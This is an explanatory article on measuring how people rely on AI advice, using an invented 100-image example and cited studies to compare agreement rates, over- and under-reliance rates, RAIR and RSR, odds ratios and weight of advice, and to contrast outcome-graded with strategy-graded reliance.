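# Measuring reliance on AI by decision quality, and comparing reliance across studies

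## What does it mean to rely on AI advice?

Reliance on AI advice is how a person uses an AI system's recommendation when making a decision. For example, a radiologist might read a scan on which software has marked a suspicious area, or a border officer might compare a traveller with a passport photograph while an algorithm reports a match. In both cases, the person makes the final decision and can follow the recommendation or overrule it.

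People can rely on AI advice poorly by following it too often or too rarely, or by following it about as often as they should but in the wrong cases. Most researchers measure reliance by counting how often people end up agreeing with the AI, or how often they accept its good advice and reject its bad advice. Another measure, from decision theory (the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty), compares what a person's decisions earn with what an ideal decision-maker would earn from the same information.

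### The standard experiment

Most experiments on reliance use a design that psychologists call the judge-advisor system, in which a person acts as judge and the AI as advisor. Each trial presents a case with a true answer that the researchers know but the participant does not. The participant studies the case, gives an initial judgement, sees the AI's recommendation, and then gives a final decision, which may keep or change the initial judgement.

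*More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for example, tested advice from one or several AIs. Participants read a profile of a person, chose between two predictions about that person and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw the AI's prediction with a plain-language explanation. To prove they had read it, they had to pick out the features the AI had highlighted. Finally, they made their prediction and rated their confidence again.

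The data from such a trial consist of the true answer, the participant's initial judgement, the AI's recommendation and the participant's final decision. Most of the evidence about reliance comes from disagreement cases, which are trials where the initial judgement and the recommendation differ. When the two match and the participant keeps that answer, researchers cannot tell whether the advice had any influence.

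If a question has only two possible answers and the person and the AI disagree, the final decision must match one of them. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) uses "reliance" in this narrow sense of selecting either the human's answer or the AI's. When more answers are possible, a person estimating a price can average their own figure with the AI's, and a doctor can settle on a diagnosis that neither the doctor nor the AI had proposed.

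Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, also assume that participants can form their own prediction about each case and that they consult the AI's recommendation before deciding. Someone who copies the AI without looking at the case, or who clicks past the advice unread, still produces a complete row of data, even though they didn't weigh one answer against another.

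### Answering before or after the advice

In a sequential protocol, people answer first, then see the advice and may revise their answer. In a concurrent protocol, they see the advice with the case from the start and answer once. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) calls these human-first and AI-first. Most research on whether people rely on AI appropriately uses the sequential protocol. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), 20 used it and four used the concurrent one, so some used both.

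Researchers prefer to record a participant's initial judgement before showing the AI's advice. In a concurrent experiment, participants see the advice from the start, so researchers never observe what they would have answered alone. If a participant's final decision matches the AI's advice, researchers can't tell whether the participant took the advice or reached the same answer independently. The initial judgement can still be defined as the answer the participant would have given alone, but researchers have to estimate it from other data, such as the answers of people who worked through the same cases without an AI.

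People can agree with an AI much more often than it influences them. In the last of three experiments in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), 86 people judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The AI was right on 92.5% of the pairs. In one condition, participants answered first and saw the AI's prediction only if it contradicted them. Their first answers matched 89.38% of the AI's correct predictions and 25.58% of its incorrect ones, or about 85% of all pairs. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched 43.58% of the time. They therefore changed about 7% of all their answers and ended up agreeing with the AI on about 91% of pairs. A concurrent experiment would show only the final agreement rate, which could easily be mistaken for heavy reliance.

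Asking people to answer before they see the advice, though, may change the behaviour that researchers want to observe. Advice that comes first can anchor a person's answer, while someone who has already answered can compare the advice with their own view. *Who Goes First?* (2022) tested both orders in radiology, and participants who made a provisional decision before seeing the AI's findings rated the advice as less useful. Similarly, in the studies that *From Evidence to Decision* surveys, experts made less use of advice when they answered first, even where the AI was more accurate than they were.

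Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026), in *Thinking Twice*, found something closer to the opposite. They gave 130 people two well-known brain teasers, the bat-and-ball and Monty Hall problems. Participants without help got 33% right, those with ChatGPT available from the start got 48.78%, and those who could first try alone got 66.67%. The difference is large, but it is weak evidence of how people weigh advice, because ChatGPT's replies were always correct and appeared only when a participant opened one of the prepared prompts. The group that could answer first was slightly smaller than the group with ChatGPT from the start but opened twice as many prompts (52 against 26), so much of the gain may have come from more people seeing the right answer. Kokje and colleagues, whose AI did make mistakes, found no significant difference in overall accuracy between concurrent and delayed advice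 in any of their experiments. The order can clearly matter, but its effect seems to depend on the task and on how people receive the advice.

### Trust, and doing better together

Reliance is a behaviour. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats overreliance as something a person does, rather than a feeling or an attitude. Trust is an attitude, and people can trust one source more but rely more on another. Students in the interview study *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more.

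People are often given an AI advisor in the hope of complementary performance, in which the human and the AI together do better than either alone. This can happen because people and AI systems often make different mistakes, so each may be able to correct the other. Ferrario and colleagues formally require the pair's error to be lower than both the human's and the AI's. They point out that this standard is relative, so a poor judge and a poor AI can meet it by doing only somewhat better together.

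Complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either alone, is a harder test than whether AI helps people. A weak judge who copies a strong AI will improve, but will do no better than the AI alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) raised this objection to earlier work on AI explanations, in which the AI was much more accurate than the people it advised. Its experiments, with 1,626 users on three tasks, found complementary performance in every condition that paired people with an AI.

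That result is not typical. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 420 papers on people working with generative AI. They expressed the results as standardised differences, which give the gap between two groups in standard deviations of the scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of the human and the AI alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments also measured the AI by itself, and results varied widely between experiments. To find out why people with AI fell short of the better of the two, researchers need a way to measure how well a person used the advice.

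### The vocabulary of decision theory

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, describe a decision with a few standard terms. The *state* is the unknown fact that the quality of the decision depends on, such as whether a flight will be late. The *signal* is everything the decision-maker can observe about the case before deciding, here the airline, the route, the time of day, and any AI forecast. The *action* is the choice, here whether to book. A *scoring rule* assigns a payoff to every combination of action and state, so each decision can be scored once the state is known. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (2023) uses the same terms for experiments on charts, where the signal is the chart.

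Two kinds of belief connect the signal to the action. A *prior belief* is the probability that a decision-maker gives to each state before seeing the signal. A *posterior belief* is the probability after seeing it. Bayes' rule gives the step from one to the other:

p(state | signal) = p(signal and state) / p(signal)

The *expected payoff* of an action is its average payoff across the possible states, weighted by each state's probability. An ideal decision-maker works out the posterior belief and takes the action with the highest expected payoff.

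*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) illustrates the terms with a physician deciding whether to order a biopsy. The payoff of a biopsy is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. The payoff of not ordering one is a fixed value in between, say 0.5. The expected payoff of a biopsy is then the probability of disease, so the physician should order one only if that probability is above 0.5.

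In an invented example, 20 of 100 patients have the disease, and an AI flags 16 of them along with 8 of the 80 healthy patients. The prior belief is 20%, so a physician with no other information should order no biopsies and will earn 50 points over the 100 patients. A flag raises the probability of disease to 16 in 24, or 67%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to 4 in 76, or about 5%. A physician who orders biopsies only for flagged patients can expect 16 points from those 24 patients and 38 from the other 76, for a total of 54, so the flags are worth four points in this decision. If going without a biopsy earned 0.7 points instead of 0.5, a 67% chance of disease would not justify the procedure, and the same flags would be worth nothing. The value of advice therefore depends on the payoffs as well as on its accuracy.

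### One hundred images

We can use an invented example to compare different measures on the same data. A person answers a yes-or-no question about each of 100 images, with advice from an AI, under a sequential protocol. Each right answer earns one point and each wrong answer earns none, so the expected payoff over the whole set is the expected number of right answers. Working alone, the person would get 70 right and the AI would get 80.

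The person and the AI agree on 60 images, and their shared answer is right on 55 of them. They disagree on the other 40, and because there are only two possible answers, either the person or the AI is right each time. Of these 40 images, 16 are clear, where the person is usually right, and 24 are blurred, where the AI is usually right.

| Type of case | Number of cases | Initial judgement right | AI right | Cases on which the person follows the AI | Expected right final decisions |
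|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 60 | 55 | 55 | keeps the shared answer | 55 |
| Disagreement, clear image | 16 | 12 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Disagreement, blurred image | 24 | 3 | 21 | 20 | 18 |
| All cases | 100 | 70 | 80 | | 81 |

In this example, the state is the true answer, and the signal includes the image, the person's initial judgement and the AI's recommendation. When the person and the AI disagree, the action amounts to choosing whose answer to submit. Someone who knows only that they disagree should hold a prior belief of 25 in 40, or 62.5%, that the AI is right. After seeing the image, they should raise that probability to 21 in 24, or 87.5%, if the image is blurred, and lower it to 4 in 16, or 25%, if it is clear.

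The person in the example responds only partly to this difference. They follow the AI on 20 of the 24 blurred images and on half of the 16 clear ones, choosing at random within each type. Of the eight clear images on which they follow the AI, it is right on two on average; of the eight on which they keep their own answer, they are right on six on average. That gives 8 right answers out of 16. On the blurred images, following the AI 20 times gives 17.5 right answers on average, and keeping their own answer four times gives 0.5, for a total of 18 out of 24. With the 55 right answers from the agreement cases, the person's expected score is 81. That is 11 points more than they would earn alone and one point more than the AI would, so the pair achieves complementary performance.

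## Which reliance figures do studies report, and what does each leave out?

The person in the 100-image example ends up with 81 right answers. That score alone doesn't show how they used the AI's advice, so researchers have devised other figures. Some compare only the final decisions with the advice, while others also use the initial judgements, the true answers, or both.

### Agreement and switching

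The simplest figure is the agreement rate, which many papers call the agreement fraction:

agreement fraction = final decisions that match the AI's recommendation / all decisions

The person in the example agrees with the AI from the start on 60 images and follows it on 28 of the other 40, so their agreement fraction is 88%. They would still have scored 60% if they had ignored the AI, which is why Ibrahim and colleagues object to measures of "advice acceptance".

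The switch fraction avoids the problem by leaving out the cases on which the two agreed at the start:

switch fraction = disagreement cases on which the person switches to the AI's answer / all disagreement cases

The switch fraction is the same quantity as the reliance level, and in the example it is 28 out of 40, or 70%. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) first defines the switch fraction as above, but later uses the name for switches as a share of all recommendations, which would give 28%.

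*Beyond AI advice* (2026) estimates a similar figure for concurrent experiments, which record no initial judgements, by comparing people who saw the AI's advice with a control group that worked without an AI. Suppose 40% of the control group disagree with the AI about a case, but only 25% of the people who saw its advice do. The advice then seems to have persuaded 15 of every 40 people who would have disagreed, an acceptance rate of 37.5%. This figure describes the group and doesn't identify which individuals changed their minds. Chance differences between the two groups can also make people appear to move away from the advice, and the study counts such cases as zero acceptance.

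Neither fraction reflects whether the advice was right. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, gave 249 people multiple-choice logic questions with advice from an AI that was right on four of every six. They then compared participants who had underestimated their own scores on the first six questions with those who had estimated them correctly. The two groups had nearly the same agreement fractions (70% and 69%) and switch fractions (50% and 53%), but the underestimators got 72% of their final answers right, compared with 61% for the other group. When their initial answer was right and the AI contradicted it, the underestimators kept it 67% of the time, compared with 41% for the other group.

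Part of that gap comes from how the researchers formed the groups. People who get more answers right have more room to underestimate their score, so the underestimators were likely to be the better performers anyway. The comparison still shows that two groups can follow an AI equally often and get quite different results.

### Three ways to label the same decision

The initial judgement, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which gives eight patterns. Raees and Papangelis divide research on appropriate reliance into three views, each with its own labels for these patterns.

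The traditional view considers only the advice and the final decision. By this standard, people should end up agreeing with right advice and disagreeing with wrong advice, whatever they thought at first. The appropriateness view, from *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023), covers only cases in which either the person or the AI was right at the start, but not both. The dominance view, from *AI Shall Have No Dominion* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023), concerns how far a technology sways its users, for better or worse, and labels all eight patterns.

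The table lists the labels and the expected number of images of each kind in the example. Some numbers are fractions because they are averages.

| Initial judgement | Advice | Final decision | Images | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 5 | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
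| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5.5 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 19.5 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 8.5 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 6.5 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
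| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | 55 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

"Over-reliance" means different things in different columns. In the traditional view, it is always a mistake. In the dominance view, it means replacing one's own answer with the AI's, so a person who corrects an error with the AI's help shows "beneficial over-reliance". In all three views, the grade for each decision depends on its outcome, even though advice that proves wrong may still have been worth following.

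### Over-reliance and under-reliance rates

The traditional view leads to two rates:

over-reliance rate = wrong recommendations that the final decision matches / all wrong recommendations

under-reliance rate = right recommendations that the final decision does not match / all right recommendations

In the example, the AI is wrong on 20 images, and the person's final answer matches the AI's on 13.5 of them, an over-reliance rate of 67.5%. The AI is right on 80 images, and the person's final answer differs from the AI's on 5.5 of them, an under-reliance rate of 6.9%.

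On five of those 13.5 images, the person had already made the same mistake as the AI. Someone who never looked at the advice would make those five mistakes too, and would have an over-reliance rate of 25%. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, consider this the main fault of the traditional view. Schemmer and colleagues think it also matters ethically whether the advice caused the mistake. An AI's advice harms a doctor who abandons a correct diagnosis because of it in a way that it doesn't harm a doctor who would have missed the disease alone.

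Papers also differ in what they divide by. Raees and Papangelis describe over-reliance in their main text as accepting wrong advice, but the formula in their appendix counts only cases where the advice turned a right initial judgement into a wrong one, and divides by all disagreement cases. That formula gives the person an over-reliance rate of 8.5 out of 40, or 21%. Dividing instead by the 15 disagreement cases on which the AI was wrong gives 57%. The same person, on the same images, has an over-reliance rate of 67.5%, 57% or 21%, depending on the formula.

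### RAIR and RSR

Schemmer and colleagues replace the traditional rates with relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

RAIR = wrong initial judgements corrected by right advice / all cases with a wrong initial judgement and right advice

RSR = right initial judgements kept against wrong advice / all cases with a right initial judgement and wrong advice

In the example, the person starts out wrong while the AI is right on 25 images, and corrects their answer on 19.5 of them, so their RAIR is 78%. They start out right while the AI is wrong on 15 images, and keep their answer on 6.5 of them, so their RSR is 43%. They usually accept the AI's help when they need it, but they give up more than half of their right answers when the AI is wrong.

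Both ratios leave out every case in which the person and the AI agreed at the start, because researchers cannot tell whether the AI influenced a person who kept a shared answer. A person who changes a shared answer has followed neither their first view nor the AI, and Schemmer and colleagues doubt that this counts as reliance. On questions with more than two options, the ratios also leave out cases in which the person and the AI gave different wrong answers.

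This excludes cases where the person and the AI already agreed, but it doesn't fully isolate the AI's influence. People sometimes change an answer because they get a second look at the question. When there are only two options, anyone who changes their answer after disagreeing with the AI is counted as switching to the AI's answer, whatever the reason. To measure how often people change their answers on a second look, researchers would need a group that answers twice without advice.

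RAIR and RSR also need to be read together, because a person can raise their RAIR just by following the AI more often, which lowers their RSR. In *More Isn't Always Better*, participants saw predictions from three AIs. Their RAIR was higher on every task when the AIs agreed, and their RSR was higher when the AIs disagreed. Agreement seems to have made people more willing to switch to the AIs' answer, whether or not it was right.

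Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 200 people, later excluding one. For each of 16 hotel reviews, participants judged whether it was genuine or fake, saw an AI's verdict, and could then revise their answer. For half the participants, the software also highlighted the words that had most affected the verdict. The AI was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers picked the reviews so that it was right on exactly half of them.

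| | Verdict only | Verdict with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| RSR | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

Without highlighting, people rejected most advice, good and bad. Highlighting raised RAIR by about nine points, a borderline significant difference (p = 0.05), while RSR fell slightly but not significantly. The authors conclude that people had not simply become readier to follow the AI, because that would have lowered RSR significantly as well. This is plausible but uncertain, because an experiment of this size could easily miss a real drop in RSR of a few points.

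The two ratios don't set a threshold for good enough reliance, so Schemmer and colleagues add a yes-or-no definition, under which reliance is appropriate if it leads to complementary performance. The person in the example meets this definition by a margin of one correct answer, even though they abandon 57% of their correct answers that the AI contradicts.

Some studies combine the two ratios into one figure, accuracy under initial disagreement:

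accuracy under initial disagreement = right final decisions in disagreement cases / all disagreement cases

In the example, this figure is 26 out of 40, or 65%. It depends heavily on how accurate the AI is. Someone who switched to the AI's answer every time, without looking at the image again, would score 25 out of 40, or 62.5%.

RSR can be calculated from very few cases. In the groups that He and colleagues compared, each participant received only two pieces of wrong advice, and these counted towards RSR only if the participant had first answered correctly. Individual scores were therefore mostly limited to 0%, 50% or 100%, and their standard deviations were between 43 and 47 percentage points.

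### The odds ratios of the dominance view

Cabitza and colleagues use odds ratios in place of proportions. The odds of an event are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it does not. Casolin and colleagues set out the two main ratios, in which N is the number of all cases with advice:

automation bias = [DOR / (N − DOR)] / [BSR / (N − BSR)]

detrimental algorithmic aversion = [DSR / (N − DSR)] / [BOR / (N − BOR)]

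The abbreviations stand for the counts in the last column of the earlier table. When the advice is wrong, DOR (detrimental over-reliance) is the number of right answers people gave up for it, and BSR (beneficial self-reliance) is the number they kept. When the advice is right, DSR (detrimental self-reliance) is the number of wrong answers people kept, and BOR (beneficial over-reliance) is the number they corrected. An automation bias above 1 means people tend to give up right answers when the AI's advice is wrong. An algorithmic aversion below 1 means people tend to accept the AI's corrections.

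For the person in the example, automation bias is (8.5/91.5) / (6.5/93.5), or 1.34, and algorithmic aversion is (5.5/94.5) / (19.5/80.5), or 0.24. These figures give much the same information as RAIR and RSR. Automation bias is above 1 exactly when RSR is below 50%, and algorithmic aversion is below 1 exactly when RAIR is above 50%.

Campagner and colleagues, several of whom also wrote the original dominance paper, argue that ratios such as RAIR and RSR usually have wider margins of error than figures calculated from the whole sample, because the ratios use only some of the cases. That is true of a simple rate, but the odds ratios gain little precision from the extra cases. Adding 900 images on which the person and the AI agreed would move automation bias in the example only from 1.34 to 1.31, because nearly all the information would still come from the same 15 images.

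Campagner and colleagues applied their measures to four medical studies, covering 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. Clinicians' final decisions agreed with the AI up to 81% of the time. But for MRI scans, the ratio that Casolin and colleagues call algorithmic aversion (and Campagner and colleagues call self-anchoring bias) was 6.94, meaning that when clinicians misread a scan and the AI's advice was right, they kept their reading much more often than they corrected it. A high agreement rate alone would not have shown this.

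They also propose an influence index, which is the agreement between the AI and the final decisions minus the agreement between the AI and the initial judgements. The highest value was 0.27, for X-rays. The subtraction neatly removes prior agreement, but an AI that led people into errors would also have a high index.

### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, people can move part of the way towards the AI's figure. Psychologists measure this with the weight of advice:

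weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

*GPT has become financially literate* (2023) used weight of advice in a task where people estimated the monthly payment needed to reach a financial goal, then saw the average of 20 answers from a GPT model. If someone's first estimate is 200, the advice is 300 and their final estimate is 250, they have moved half the distance to the advice, so the weight of advice is 0.5. A value of 0 means they ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it.

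The weight of advice becomes erratic when the advice is close to the initial estimate. If the initial estimate is 200 and the advice is 202, a final estimate of 206 gives a weight of 3, and a final estimate of 190 gives −5. Researchers commonly replace values above 1 with 1 and values below 0 with 0, as the financial study did, so a small change of mind can be recorded as complete acceptance or complete rejection of the advice.

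*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) deals with the problem in two ways. One is to drop rounds in which the advice and the initial estimate were less than five units apart, and then limit the remaining ratios to between 0 and 1. The other is to fit a single weight to all the rounds by least squares. Before any limits are imposed, that weight is an average of the separate ratios in which each round counts in proportion to the square of the gap:

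pooled weight = sum of (gap² × weight of advice) / sum of gap²

A round with a gap of 100 therefore counts 2,500 times as much as a round with a gap of 2. This weighting makes the result more stable, but the result mostly reflects how people respond to advice far from their own view.

Even a stable average can hide different behaviour, since an average weight of 0.5 might mean that everyone moved halfway towards the advice, or that half the participants adopted it and half ignored it. The average also doesn't show whether the advice was good. People who move halfway towards a badly wrong number get the same weight as people who move halfway towards the correct answer.

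Published formulas also differ. The formula in Campagner and colleagues' table of measures uses absolute values, so a person who moved from 200 to 150 after advice of 300 would also score 0.5, despite moving away from the advice. The appendix to Raees and Papangelis inverts the fraction, so a small response to advice would produce a large value.

### Which measures researchers use

*Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on AI explanations, found no universal definition of appropriate reliance. A more recent review by Raees and Papangelis suggests there is still none. They selected 22 experiments, most published between 2023 and 2025, from 729 search results. Ten of the experiments took the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view.

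| Measure | Studies, out of 22 |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 16 |
| Over-reliance rate | 13 |
| RAIR | 10 |
| RSR | 9 |
| Agreement fraction | 8 |
| Switch fraction | 8 |
| Under-reliance rate | 8 |
| Accuracy under initial disagreement | 5 |

These counts probably understate how common agreement and switch fractions are in the wider field, because the review left out studies that reported only accuracy, agreement or switching. A few researchers also account for much of RAIR's popularity. Of the ten studies that report it, five are by Gaole He, Ujwal Gadiraju and colleagues, and three were co-written by Niklas Kühl, who helped invent the measure.

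Five studies reported over-reliance but not under-reliance. This is risky when researchers are testing a warning or a new interface, because anything that makes people distrust the AI will reduce over-reliance, even if they also start to reject good advice.

The experiments had about 309 participants on average. Twenty of the 22 used lay people or crowd workers, and seven used simulated AI, in which researchers imitate an AI system instead of building one. Simulation lets researchers control when the advice is wrong, which helps them get enough cases to calculate RSR. But the results may be a poor guide to how a radiologist treats software they have used for years.

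### Counting mistakes without pricing them

The table below compares the person in the example with two people who make the same initial judgements but never look at the images again. One never follows the AI when it disagrees with them, and the other always does.

| | Never follows the AI | Person in the example | Always follows the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 60% | 88% | 100% |
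| Switch fraction | 0% | 70% | 100% |
| Over-reliance rate | 25% | 67.5% | 100% |
| Under-reliance rate | 31% | 6.9% | 0% |
| RAIR | 0% | 78% | 100% |
| RSR | 100% | 43% | 0% |
| Accuracy under initial disagreement | 37.5% | 65% | 62.5% |
| Right final decisions | 70 | 81 | 80 |

RAIR and RSR describe the three people clearly, but ranking them also requires knowing the mix of cases. In this set of images, raising RAIR by ten percentage points adds 2.5 right answers, because there are 25 errors for the AI to correct. Raising RSR by ten points adds only 1.5. A warning that raised RSR by ten points and lowered RAIR by ten would therefore leave the person with one fewer right answer, but with a different mix of cases the same warning could help.

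The percentages in the table also leave out payoffs. If wrongly answering "no" were penalized ten times as heavily as wrongly answering "yes", every percentage would stay the same, although the person's losses might be much larger. Accuracy matches the payoff here only because each right answer earns one point and each wrong answer earns none.

Even with those simple payoffs, none of the figures shows how much the person lost by using the advice badly. Someone who always knew whether to trust themselves or the AI would get 95 images right, 14 more than the person does, but the images don't contain enough information for anyone to always know this. On the clear images, for instance, the AI is right in a quarter of disagreements, and nothing in the example reveals which quarter. The person therefore couldn't have been expected to get all 14 right, but the measures count every missed answer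 the same way.

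## Is it a mistake to follow advice that turns out to be wrong?

A person who follows the AI on a blurred image in the example has an 87.5% chance of being right. If the AI is wrong about that image, most reliance measures still count this as a mistake. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call this standard *outcome-graded reliance*, under which people rely appropriately if they accept right advice and reject wrong advice. They prefer *strategy-graded reliance*, where people should accept advice when the AI is more likely than they are to be right, and reject it otherwise.

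### Sound choices with bad luck

Fok and Weld object to outcome grading partly because nobody can tell whether reliance was appropriate until the outcome is known. By this standard, a patient who goes to the best doctor in the world and has an unlucky outcome was wrong to go.

Outcome grading can also mark one of two identical decisions as right and the other as wrong. Suppose two loan applications contain the same details, and the AI predicts that neither borrower will default. One repays the loan and the other defaults. A loan officer who followed the AI both times would be graded as relying on it appropriately once and over-relying on it once, although the officer could not have told from the applications which borrower would default.

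People also seem to judge each other's decisions partly by how they turn out. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, found that people rated a decision lower after a bad result, even when they knew everything the decision-maker had known. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated their first experiment with 692 people and found the same bias. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of more than 2,000 people, included a question about a physician who went ahead with a heart operation. On a scale from −3 to 3, people rated the decision 1.66 on average if the operation succeeded and 0.88 if the patient died. Yet the operation was safer in the case where the patient died, with a 2% risk of death compared with 8% in the case where it succeeded.

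### How an ideal decision-maker would score

In the 100-image example, the person and the AI disagree on 24 blurred images and 16 clear ones. The best policy is to follow the AI on those blurred images and ignore it on the clear ones. This gives 88 right answers on average, the highest average possible using only what the images show. The table compares this policy's results with those of the person in the example and of someone who ignores the advice.

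| | Ignores the advice | Person in the example | Ideal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right final decisions | 70 | 81 | 88 |
| Over-reliance rate | 25% | 67.5% | 40% |
| Under-reliance rate | 31% | 6.9% | 5% |
| RAIR | 0% | 78% | 84% |
| RSR | 100% | 43% | 80% |

The ideal policy accepts eight of the AI's 20 wrong recommendations, an over-reliance rate of 40%. Three of the eight are for blurred images, on which the AI was more likely to be right than the person. On the other five, the person and the AI made the same mistake. Avoiding those would require rejecting answers that both of them gave, which are right 55 times out of 60. Someone who ignores the AI has a lower over-reliance rate than the ideal policy, but gets 18 fewer answers right.

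RAIR (errors corrected by right advice) and RSR (right answers kept against wrong advice) give a fairer picture because they leave out the shared mistakes. Even the ideal policy scores below 100% on both, and with the same information it could raise one only by lowering the other. The person's RAIR of 78% and RSR of 43% should therefore be compared with the ideal policy's 84% and 80%. Their RAIR is close to the ideal policy's, so most of the room for improvement is in RSR.

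Luck matters more when each participant sees only a few cases. Someone who initially disagrees with the AI on four blurred cases, and sensibly follows it each time, has a 41% chance of making at least one "over-reliance" error, if the AI's mistakes are independent.

Which decisions count as mistakes also depends on the standard. The next table sorts the person's 40 disagreement cases by whether they chose the answer more likely to be right and whether that answer was right.

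| | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the likelier answer | 23.5 | 4.5 |
| Chose the less likely answer | 2.5 | 9.5 |

Of these decisions, 14 count as mistakes under outcome grading and 12 under strategy grading, but only 9.5 count as mistakes under both. Outcome grading also counts 2.5 poor choices as correct because they happened to work out, such as switching to the AI's answer on a clear image in one of the rare cases where the AI was right.

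### Relying too little and too much at once

Guo and colleagues argue that outcome grading leads researchers into a contradiction. People with an AI often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests people should have followed it more. But when researchers sort the mistakes by outcome, most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, which suggests people should have followed it less.

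The same data can suggest both under-reliance and over-reliance, as a recent experiment shows. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high, with advice from an AI that was right for 75% of the cars. Participants' average accuracy ranged from 61.8% to 66.9% across four groups, each shown a different version of the advice display. All four groups would have done better by copying the AI every time, so they appear to have under-relied on it. Yet they accepted between 56% and 65% of its wrong recommendations and rejected only 23% to 32% of its right ones, which looks like over-reliance.

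When a question has two possible answers, the accuracy of people working with an AI is:

joint accuracy = AI accuracy − right advice rejected + wrong advice rejected

Of all decisions in the experiment, people rejected right advice in 20.8% and wrong advice in 9.7%, so their accuracy was 75 − 20.8 + 9.7, or 63.9%. The formula leaves out wrong advice that people accepted, because the AI working alone would have made those mistakes too. Accepting wrong advice therefore kept people from a perfect score, but it doesn't explain why they did worse than the AI. The apparent contradiction arises because one comparison is with the AI and the other is with a perfect score.

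The choice of comparison matters when researchers try to improve the results. In the car experiment, a warning that made people a little more likely to reject any recommendation would have reduced over-reliance but also made their decisions less accurate, because three-quarters of the recommendations were right. Guo and colleagues point out that people can go wrong for different reasons. People who misjudge the AI's overall accuracy might benefit from seeing its track record, while those who know its track record but follow the AI on the wrong cases might need clearer information about each case or a stronger incentive to think about it.

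### What could the person have known?

To use strategy grading, researchers have to decide what information a person should base their expectations on. Fok and Weld discuss several possibilities. A person might consider only how accurate the AI has been in the past. They might also look at the case itself, as photographers do when they override a camera's automatic exposure in snow. Or they might consider what the AI recommends. If it rarely raises false alarms, they can accept its alarms and spend their time checking the cases it clears.

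Whether a decision counts as a mistake can depend on the information used to judge it. In the 100-image example, the AI is right 80% of the time and the person 70%. Judged by those track records alone, the person should follow the AI whenever they disagree, so keeping their own answer on a clear image would be under-reliance. But if we also consider how clear the image is, following the AI on a clear image is over-reliance.

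The car experiment raises the same problem with real people. Some participants saw two extra assessments by the AI, one based only on the photographs and one based only on the car's specifications. When these agreed, showing them raised acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0%, but lowered rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed, so agreement was no reason to trust it more. But participants got no feedback from which to learn this, and in everyday life agreement between two sources is often a sign that they are right. Whether participants relied on the AI badly depends on whether we judge them by the experiment's true statistics or by what they could reasonably have believed.

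Outcome grading avoids this problem because it doesn't require a model of what the person could have known. If researchers randomly assign people to groups and give every group the same cases, bad luck should affect the groups about equally. A difference between the groups' over-reliance rates can then be informative, even though nobody should expect a rate of zero.

Ibrahim and colleagues want to extend outcome grading to chatbots, including for questions that have no single right answer. They suggest that someone overrelies on a chatbot when they rely on it and don't achieve the outcome they wanted. This is practical, but it makes luck more of a problem. Someone who follows good career advice from a chatbot and still loses their job in a recession would count as overrelying. The definition also applies a counterfactual test to only one of the two errors. Failing without the chatbot counts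 as underreliance only if using it would have brought success, but failing with it counts as overreliance even if the person would have failed anyway.

Another weakness of strategy grading is that its result is only yes or no, however serious the error. Guo and colleagues make this objection to the usual outcome-based definition, but it applies here too. Ignoring the AI makes almost no difference on average if the AI has a 51% chance of being right and the person has a 49% chance, but it is a serious error if the chances are 99% and 1%. Strategy grading counts each of these as one case of under-reliance.

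### When people can check the answer

The two standards give nearly the same result when people can check advice just by inspecting it. Someone who can see that an answer is wrong has no good reason to expect it to be right, so accepting it is a mistake by either standard. Fok and Weld argue that an AI's explanation improves someone's decision only to the extent that it helps them verify the AI's answer.

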